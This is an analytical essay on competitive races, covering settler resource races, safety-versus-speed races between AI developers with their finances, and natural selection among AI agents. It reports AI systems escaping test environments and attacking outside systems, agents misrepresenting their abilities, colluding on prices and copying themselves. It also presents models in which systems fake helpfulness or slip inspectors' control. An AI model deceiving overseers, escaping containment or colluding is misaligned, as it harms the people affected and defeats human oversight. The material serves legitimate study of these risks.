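How much is wasted then depends on whether the race for a resource ever ends. A fisherman who catches a fish owns that fish but not the fishing ground, so the race starts again every season. Settlers who own an oasis permanently have to race for it only once, but if others can take it from them at any time, the race continues much as it does in the fishery. In a raffle for each year's income, two equal rivals would between them spend half of it on fighting, ten would spend 90%, and they would never be able to enjoy the rest in peace. Even faithful instructions would not help settlers in this position, because they could never safely follow them.

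Hanson and Sandberg both think defence would be easier than attack. Hanson argues that travel between oases takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed one would use more than it gained, though long-range weapons might destroy it. Sandberg suggests that owners could threaten to use up their resources instead of surrendering them, so an invader would spend resources on the invasion and gain nothing. This threat would not stop someone who attacked out of hatred or to get rid of a future rival. Neither argument applies well to a small settlement that has only just landed.

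If defence proved hard, Shulman thought settlers could at least use their resources quickly for computation. That might be very wasteful, because energy can support far more computation in the distant future, when the universe is colder. Sandberg cites work suggesting that using resources too early could reduce the computation they support by a factor of 10³⁰. On that estimate, owners who rushed to use their resources for fear of losing them would destroy far more value than the race itself.

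Secure ownership therefore matters more than the length of the race or the reliability of the probes' instructions. If ownership is secure, the expansion of the universe eventually ends the race, and settlers with other goals lose very little by taking part. They would still need to keep those goals until the race ends, which is easier over fewer generations. They would also have to agree early about who owns what, because, as Sandberg points out, nobody can enforce rules across such distances once the probes have left.

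## Do races between AI developers use up profits and safety?

An AI developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the frontier of capability, can lose first place within months, so it has to keep spending to hold its position. This can use up its profit, as well as the time and money it could otherwise put into safety without losing customers and investors to a less careful rival. Profit and caution don't always go together, since a monopolist can be rich and careless, and a company that loses billions can still be careful for as long as its backers will pay for it.

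### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

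Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

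s = μ/(en),

or the teams choose total safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, s is ½. Each team then has a 25% chance of ending up with a working AI, compared with 50% if both had taken every precaution. With n teams, each loses (n − 1)/n of the chance it could have had, which is the same share of the prize that equal rivals spend in a Tullock raffle.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its safety far enough to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ to win, which is also what winning would be worth to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the runner-up's hostility to the leader, with 1 meaning complete hostility. The runner-up stops trying when these two values are equal,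 at s = Δ/e. A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a completely hostile rival therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one who is 0.9 ahead chooses 0.9.

In the third version, teams know only their own capability. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, so it gambles, while a strong team is more careful. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when μ is 1:

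| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes every race safer, and races are always safest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. More teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. If μ is 6, so that skill matters much more than skipping precautions, and enmity is 0.5, going from two such teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because it is less likely that all of them are weak. When teams know each other's capabilities too, the same change raises the risk from 8% to 19%, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability.

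In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the version of their model in which teams are ignorant was close to reality, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores with most new AI models, so the version with full information fits better, and in that version a narrow lead is dangerous. The number of teams close enough to win also matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes have no chance of reaching the front, and in Armstrong's model a team that can't win doesn't affect the leader.

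The direction of the figures in the table is much more reliable than their exact values. The table is based on a single race in which the winner takes everything and every precaution slows the developer down. Real developers release several models a year, and the one in second place still has paying customers, which makes losing less bad and so lowers e.

### When does the pessimistic result reverse?

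The result depends on how much a precaution slows a team down. Suppose the team with the highest c − ks wins, where k measures this slowdown. The formula for teams without information becomes s = μ/(ken). If k falls from 1 to ½, two completely hostile teams take all possible precautions instead of half of them. If k is zero or negative, because customers prefer a model that doesn't delete their files or because a well-understood model is easier to improve, there is no trade-off between safety and winning, and a negative k means that safety helps a team win.

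Some safety precautions also help a developer compete, but others don't. Training a coding model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. Waiting three months to check whether the model is secretly pursuing some other goal doesn't increase that quarter's sales. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes ignoring safety as faster and easier, which is probably right for the precautions that matter most in a disaster.

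The incentive to be careless also depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race that lasts for a number of development steps. Safe participants pay for precautions and move at normal speed, unsafe ones move faster, and the risk falls only on the participants who take it. In a simplified version, suppose that a careless team always beats a careful one unless a setback, which has probability p, puts it out of the race, and ignore the cost of precautions. Two careful teams each win half the time. Against a careful rival, a careless team wins with probability 1 − p, so carelessness is better only if p is below 50%. Against a careless rival, a careless team wins with probability (1 − p²)/2 and a careful one with probability p, so care is better once p is above about 41%.

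If two teams each face a high enough risk of ruining themselves, both will be careful even without an agreement or law. Recklessness helps a team only in short races, because the risk of a setback accumulates with each step. If carelessness brings a 2% risk of a setback at every step, the chance of at least one setback passes 50% after 35 steps.

People may not calculate in this way, however. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' early choices, their opponents' choices and the fear of falling behind all pushed them toward unsafe development,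 so attitudes to risk alone could not explain the results. Companies have much more to lose than laboratory volunteers, but they also have investors pressing them to hurry.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. The best choice can depend on how much a developer gains by racing alone. Suppose two developers each get 4 if both go slowly and 2 if both race, and a developer that goes slowly while the other races gets 1. If racing alone brings 5, each should race whatever the other does. If it brings only 3, because the winner also lives in a less safe world, each should go slowly as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

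### What do AI developers earn?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before listing its shares. In the first half of the year it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That left 85 cents of every dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After also paying for marketing and the fees of the cloud companies that resell its models, Anthropic had 66 cents left. On these figures, competition has not pushed prices close to the cost of running a model.

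Prices are still falling. Anthropic told investors that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cost about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical workloads. It attributed the savings to both lower prices and greater efficiency, and said it had kept its margins. When costs fall as fast as prices, customers can pay much less without reducing the developer's margins.

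But most of the revenue left after serving customers goes into the next model. At least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's computing bill for the half-year went on training, research and internal use. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* puts the company's operating loss for the same period at $693 million, or about 4% of revenue, compared with 184% a year before. The reported net loss of $81 billion is mostly an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. In the second quarter Anthropic made its first operating profit, of $974 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that it lost $567 million in the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* attributes that loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which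 costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2 billion of charges for a donation programme.

If Anthropic could stop training new models and keep selling the old ones, the 66 cents would be surplus. OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1*, cites a line in the filing that suggests it can't. Models released in the six months to September brought in over 80% of the third quarter's revenue, whereas most software companies can sell a product for years after writing it. OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of research and development as a cost of staying in business would lower the first-half gross margin to about 55%. By the same arithmetic, counting all of it would leave about 26%, before marketing and administration.

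Economic profit is lower still, because it also subtracts a normal return for investors. Investors had put $141 billion into Anthropic by September, and an 8% return on that would be about $11 billion a year, far more than the company earns. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was in a worse position in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.1 billion and its operating loss at $20.9 billion, based on accounts that a journalist made public.

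None of this proves that competition has eliminated profit for good. Low profits are normal for a company whose revenue has grown 14-fold in a year, because it has strong reason to invest. Investors evidently expect much higher profits later. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a price that valued the company at around $2 trillion. Anthropic would need profits of $160 billion a year to earn 8% on that sum without further growth. But the price reflects buyers' hopes, and buyers have often been wrong about new industries.

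### Do high costs and a small number of leaders protect profit?

Training a frontier model costs a lot before the developer can sell anything, which keeps most companies out. Suppose demand is the same as in the earlier example of free entry, P = 20 − Q/10, but each unit costs only 2 to supply and every firm must first spend 150 on training. Each firm chooses how much to sell, given what the others sell. With three firms, the price settles at 6.5 and each firm earns 202.5 before training costs, or 52.5 after them. A fourth firm would reduce each firm's earnings before training costs to 129.6, which is less than the cost of training, so no fourth firm enters. The three firms keep 18% of their revenue as economic profit for as long as these conditions hold.

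High training costs keep new rivals out, but they don't stop the three firms from spending their profits to compete with one another. The training bill isn't fixed, and if a better model wins customers from the other two, each firm has a reason to spend more than 150. Once all three spend 202.5, their profit is gone, even though no new rival has entered and the price is still more than three times the cost of supply.

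Anthropic roughly fits this pattern, with a large margin on each sale but very little profit overall. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals alone would cost $103 billion a year, more than twice its annual revenue at the second quarter's pace. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that revenue must grow to hundreds of billions a year to recoup this spending. Meanwhile, some of the industry's profit goes to the owners of scarce chips and data centres. Anthropic says that demand regularly exceeds its capacity, and OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan in September for the same reason, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

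Cheaper models limit how much leading developers can charge. Many of these models, including the best Chinese ones, are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Many firms can offer the same model, and competition between them should push its price close to the cost of running it. Suppose a business earns $100 from each task that an AI system completes, and an open-weight model completes 80% of tasks at a cost of $5 per attempt. A developer whose model completes 90% can charge up to $15 per attempt. If the open-weight model improves to 88%, the developer can charge at most $7. The developer's margin depends on its lead, so it has to keep racing to keep any margin.

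This pressure is real, though its size is hard to measure. t3n's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a German report on a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, notes that American firms such as Airbnb had begun to use Chinese models because they cost much less. It puts the model's training cost at about $4.6 million, compared with billions for OpenAI's, but such figures often leave out earlier research and failed attempts. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who sees a similar threat from Nvidia, which can offer good models cheaply because it makes its money on chips.

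Rivals can also learn from the leader's products. Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. OnlyCFO thinks most of this revenue came from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. If that is right, Anthropic earns perhaps $4 billion a year from companies that are using its models to catch up.

So far, the leading AI developers have kept good margins on what they sell but have had little left after paying to stay in front. Their finances could improve if training became cheaper or one company pulled well ahead. They could also worsen quickly, because customers can leave much faster than a developer can get out of a ten-year contract for computing power.

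### What have developers given up for safety?

In July 2026, an AI agent built on two OpenAI models left the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The same month, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 people in the industry then signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

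OpenAI slowed down by itself, pausing some of its training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes "significant costs and delays" to research from the new security rules, and a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing power used by whatever it monitors. If Anthropic paid 20% more for all its computing for training, research and internal use, the extra cost over half a year would be about $1.2 billion, which is more than its profit in its best quarter but only 7% of its revenue.

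On 20 September, a research model got around the barriers meant to keep it off the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires safety cases, which are written arguments with evidence that a model is safe enough for the next stage, and it acknowledges that they slow its releases.

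If the race had used up all the surplus for safety, OpenAI could not have lost several weeks to pauses and still kept its place near the front. But the pauses were short. Much of the work on its Astra model was still suspended in the middle of August, and GPT-6 Astra was on sale before the middle of September. The pauses also followed visible failures that could have led to lawsuits and lost customers, so OpenAI was partly protecting itself, as the careful teams do when a setback is their own problem. They are weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to a danger that hadn't yet embarrassed anyone and would mostly harm other people.

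Moonshot gave up some of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the change. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would extend what attackers could do, which makes sense because nobody can recall a model after its release. The change may have lost Moonshot little revenue, since the company kept general coding skills in the training and few paying customers want help with hacking. China had also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier.

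Promises to go slowly often depend on what competitors do. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". It may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment. This is reasonable if the danger is already present and one company's caution no longer helps, but it also means that the least careful developer can weaken the standards of the others.

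By 11 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a joint pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra, as The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports. Selling a finished model puts pressure on other developers to respond, even though it is not the same as rushing the next one.

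Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that it will let in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. On his reading, Anthropic also warns investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It is hard to see how Anthropic could fully keep that promise if its warning is accurate and its rivals don't slow down.

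If both chief executives mean what they say, they are in the version of the game where each would go slowly if they could trust the other, but neither can easily check. OpenAI has since said it will push for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

### What does the law require?

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, to follow it, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Each developer decides what its plan contains and may change the plan if it publishes the change. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce the large-scale risks they pose, keep them secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they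 comply.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, matches the company's practices to both sets of rules. The legal duties apply above certain amounts of training computing power, and the framework says that some of OpenAI's internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The law therefore sets a minimum, and most of the caution described above was the company's own decision.

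California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or roughly $1 billion for Anthropic. The EU fine is enough to change a developer's decision about whether to finish a round of tests, though perhaps not about whether to give up its lead.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a legal minimum safety level works because it slows all teams equally, so no team loses the race by obeying. The two hostile teams that knew nothing about each other's capability chose a safety level of 0.5. If a law holds both to 0.9, the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 10% and each team's chance of ending up with a working AI rises from 25% to 45%, so both should welcome the law.

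If the law covers only one of the two teams, the other will undercut it. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.75, because at lower levels too many of its own wins would end in disaster. It then wins 64% of the time, and the overall risk of disaster is about 20%. That is twice the risk under a law that binds both teams, but well below the 50% risk in a race without any law. The covered team's chance of success is only 32%, so it has good reason to lobby for repeal or move its work somewhere else.

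## What does selection do to AI agents that compete for resources?

Developers choose how to train their AI models but not which ones succeed. Customers run millions of copies of a popular model, and their payments fund its successor, while an unpopular model soon goes out of use. Over many generations of models, this could change what AI systems are like without anyone deciding to change them, much as markets gradually shift wealth toward people who save.

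### Do AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection?

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI systems will meet all three.

AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own, already differ a great deal. Companies adapt models by training them further, and even two agents that run on the same model can behave differently if they have different system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Later agents resemble earlier ones because people copy and modify what worked, and even a model trained from scratch reuses successful designs and data. Competitors also imitate each other. Hendrycks gives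 the example of Microsoft, which replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the technology behind Google's Chrome. Agents also spread at different rates, because companies run more copies of the ones that serve them well.

Hendrycks expects the agents that spread fastest to have few scruples. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can, and more. If the extra options are sometimes profitable, the companies that use such agents will grow and others will copy them. He calls this behaviour selfish, meaning it helps a design spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends anything. He also expects selection to favour agents that deceive people, gather power and resist being switched off. Less caring agents would outcompete those that care about humans, so it would not be enough for only some developers to build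 caring agents.

Suppose half the agents in some trade never break the law, and the other half break it when they are unlikely to get caught, which lets them leave 10% more copies in each generation. After 50 generations, the lawbreakers would outnumber the law-abiding agents by 117 to one. That would take about 12 years if companies replaced their agents every three months, or one year if they replaced them every week. But the 10% advantage is an assumption. If the police caught the lawbreakers often enough, or enough customers avoided them, they would leave fewer copies than the law-abiding agents and could disappear just as quickly.

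### Breeding or wild selection?

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that domestic dogs meet them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders let some dogs have more offspring than others. Many breeds have become meek and obedient because owners killed aggressive dogs or didn't breed from them. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding but draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection in the wild.

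On one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, while AI systems are fully domesticated because developers decide which models to release and which to retire. The outcome of domestication depends on what the breeders want, so domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and armies may want AI systems that kill.

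Market competition could still produce something that no breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that air travel has become much safer even though airlines compete hard. Passengers care about crashes, regulators investigate them, and a careless airline can go out of business. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

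They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and even its makers don't understand how it works inside. But breeders also knew nothing about genes for most of history. Their ignorance sometimes had bad results, such as poisonous potatoes, but it didn't make their crops selfish. This is a good reply to the claim that selection must produce selfish AI, but it is less reassuring about harms that are harder to notice than a plane crash or a poisonous potato.

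*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (April 2026), distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the standard for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous, but thinks the paper overstates how close we are to it. He takes the danger from evolution more seriously than the better-known argument that any intelligent system will seek to preserve itself because survival helps with almost every goal. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, whether living or digital.

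Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeding can go wrong too. Developers can judge a complex system only by how it behaves in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a developer who tests it on 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the model then performs a billion tasks after release, it will cause about a thousand disasters. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They wrote that this was not yet evolution, but that it could let AI move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem one.

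In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that breeders had always judged animals by their outward traits. That is true, but a breeder's mistake affected only one litter at first, whereas a model's flaw is in every copy from the day of its release. He also argued that a model that misleads people isn't really deceiving them, because its spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This seems too strong. If people keep the models that please them and retire the others, a model may well spread further by misleading them about the quality of its work.

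The two sides are closer on policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of his opponents works, calls for complete and central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Neither side has supplied a way to tell when a system has begun to escape such control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable limits, because without them regulators can't apply the distinction between breeding and an open ecosystem.

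### Two markets for arithmetic

Until recently, this debate had little experimental evidence. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested what selection does when agents have no chance to scheme. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind most chatbots.) They put 20 agents in a simulated market for 25 rounds. In each round, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts.

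Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for each answer it submitted, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, errors were free, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, Pilgrim and colleagues picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the rules of the market. The agents had no memory and received no feedback on their performance.

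There was also a neutral condition, without payments or bankruptcies, in which two randomly chosen agents left each round and altered copies of other randomly chosen agents took their places. Any change there would come from the rewriting and from chance. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens in round 1 | Tokens in round 25 |
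|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Agents in the first market became careful, and late prompts included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". In the second, late prompts instructed agents to answer quickly without showing their working, and one began "You are a silent calculator". Language models do long multiplication much better when they write out the steps, so selection for short answers also led to more wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more were usually more accurate (correlation 0.82).

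In the first market, about half of the rise in accuracy also occurred in the neutral condition, which had no selection. This was apparently because the model tends to add detail when it rewrites a prompt, though the neutral changes were too uncertain to rule out chance. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with selection (94%) than without it (67%), but token use did not differ significantly. The collapse in the second market is much clearer evidence of selection, because it ran against any such tendency to add detail. In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

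The second market paid for any answer, even a wrong one. Real buyers would usually stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. But they may not notice errors in a legal summary or a long piece of code, and nearly all of them care about the cost of tokens.

The averages give a rough estimate of how many answers buyers would have to check. Agents from the first market used 283 more tokens per problem than agents from the second, and were right 84 percentage points more often. If a market charged one unit per token and also fined errors, accuracy would pay only if the average fine per error, counting errors nobody caught, was more than about 340 units. If the fine for a caught error was 500 units, buyers would have to check about two thirds of the answers to keep the fast, careless agents from doing better.

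The experiment also shows that selection doesn't always remove an agent's surplus. In the first market, an agent makes money if it is right more than 80% of the time, and at 94% it gains an average of 70 units a round. Competition couldn't reduce this gain, because the payment was fixed at 100 and the number of agents at 20. With free entry, copies of the successful agents could have offered to work for less until the gain disappeared. In the second market, an agent that used 160 tokens lost 60 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in its 17th round, so agents were still under pressure to write less.

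Boudry and Friederich could fairly describe these agents as domesticated, since people wrote the rules and controlled the copying. The result extends their argument by suggesting that breeders who select for one trait may get another they didn't want, even if no agent has a selfish aim. In aviation, by contrast, customers could see the trait that mattered.

### Competing for approval

Buyers who do judge the work can also reward harmful behavior. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tuned language models to compete for customers, votes or attention. According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary, models that learned to win an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully. A dishonest message can win approval because the audience sees how persuasive it is but often can't check whether it's true.

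In other experiments, agents could revise their own strategies. Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after each attempt. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Tian (2026) found that two competing sellers could end up coordinating their prices when another model gave them strategic advice. This coordination keeps a surplus for the sellers at the buyers' expense.

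Selection can make agents more or less cooperative, depending on the model they are built on. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a donor game, in which players repeatedly decide how much to give to others. After each of ten generations, the more successful half of the agents survived, and new agents chose their strategies after receiving the survivors' advice. Cooperation and earnings rose over the generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did not rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. Cooperation fell among those built on GPT-4o.

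The three groups played under the same rules, so the outcome depended on what the models were like to begin with. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that the changes might reflect how each model tends to write new strategies and have little to do with selection. The neutral condition in the arithmetic experiment addresses this problem. All three models are also long out of date.

### When does helping humans survive selection?

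Animals often cooperate with relatives or with partners who can return a favour. Hendrycks doubts that either reason would lead a far more capable AI to help humans, but *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) suggests that AI systems might for some time need humans to restore them after a failure. Copies of the same model share software and infrastructure, so one failure can stop them all at once. If people then restore the systems that have been useful to them, being helpful makes a system more likely to recover.

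Lo and Zhao call a family of copies with the same inherited behaviour a lineage. In each generation, meaning one cycle of training and deployment, there is a probability p of a shared failure. The lineage does a share f of its work for humans and uses the rest to make more copies of itself. Helpful work costs a fraction c of the resources that could have gone into copying. If people restore only helpful copies after a failure, and copies can't recover without people, the number that survive is proportional to f. The lineage's long-run growth is then

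p·ln f + (1 − p)·ln(1 − fc),

plus a constant. A little more helpful work adds p/f to the first term and takes (1 − p)c/(1 − fc) from the second. The gain and the loss balance at f = p/c.

If failures happen in 2% of generations and helping humans full-time reduces growth by 10%, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run spends 20% of its effort on helping. A lineage that never helps grows faster until the first failure, when nobody restores it, while one that always helps survives every failure but grows too slowly between them to keep up.

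This assumes that people always know which copies to restore. In the fuller model, they restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. Copies can also recover on their own, and a measures how much they can do for themselves compared with what people can do for them. The best share of helpful work is then

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative. With p = 2% and c = 10%, the formula gives:

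| How accurately people restore helpful copies (s) | AI can't restore itself | AI has 10% of human capacity | AI has 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Selection removes helpfulness if people are less than about 86% accurate, even when AI systems depend on them completely. It also does so, however accurate people are, once AI systems can do about 20% as much to restore themselves as people can do to restore them. Gratitude toward AI systems in general makes no difference. If useful AI makes humanity richer and humanity then supports all AI systems equally, unhelpful lineages receive the same support without the burden of helping.

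In this model, helping humans persists in an AI lineage only to the extent that it brings in the resources it uses. The same is true of art and generosity in the strongest version of the claim about competition.

People could do better by rewarding helpful systems all the time instead of only after failures. With s at 90%, an extra reward worth at least 12.5% of what a copy normally earns would make complete helpfulness the fastest way to grow. Constant rewards are closer to the present situation, since AI developers depend heavily on paying customers. But they work only if customers pay for what helps people, and the experiments with approval give some reason to doubt that customers do.

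Lo and Zhao also show how the conditions could disappear. As AI becomes better at repairing itself, a lineage eventually gains more protection from putting resources into self-repair than from helping people, and its helpfulness then drops abruptly to zero. Even without better technology, a growing AI population may have to share a limited number of human repairers, so each copy gains less by pleasing them. People may also stop distinguishing between systems, since checking takes effort and they can free-ride on one another's checks.

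Some helpfulness isn't necessarily enough, either. In the model, unhelpful AI activity harms people, and the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with AI systems that could partly restore themselves. In 52% of them, helpfulness rose in time to secure continued human growth within ten human generations, so the outcome depended largely on when failures occurred. AI systems that can't restore themselves at all are less dangerous, because if people decline, AI declines too and people can then recover.

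Nobody knows the values of p and c, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The 20% in the best case also depends on how long a generation lasts, because p and c apply to one cycle. The model assumes that copies choose independently, and it leaves out most of what companies do to shape their products. Its more general point doesn't depend on the exact numbers: agents' dependence on humans protects humans only if humans can tell which agents have helped.

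### Why harsher penalties can reward pretence

For now, people also have a more direct method, which is to restrict the AI systems they judge harmful. In a second model, Lo and Zhao suppose that helping costs 10% of a system's growth and that inspectors misjudge 10% of the systems that don't try to fool them. A system can also pay 15% to pass as helpful while serving only itself, or 20% to spread through channels that inspectors don't control. The penalty is the share of its new copies that a system loses if inspectors judge it unhelpful. This gives the following growth, where 1 is the growth of an unhelpful system that nobody punishes:

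| Penalty | Openly unhelpful | Helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A small penalty isn't worth avoiding. A very large one removes the openly unhelpful systems, but it also falls on the one in ten helpful systems that inspectors misjudge, while successful pretenders escape it.

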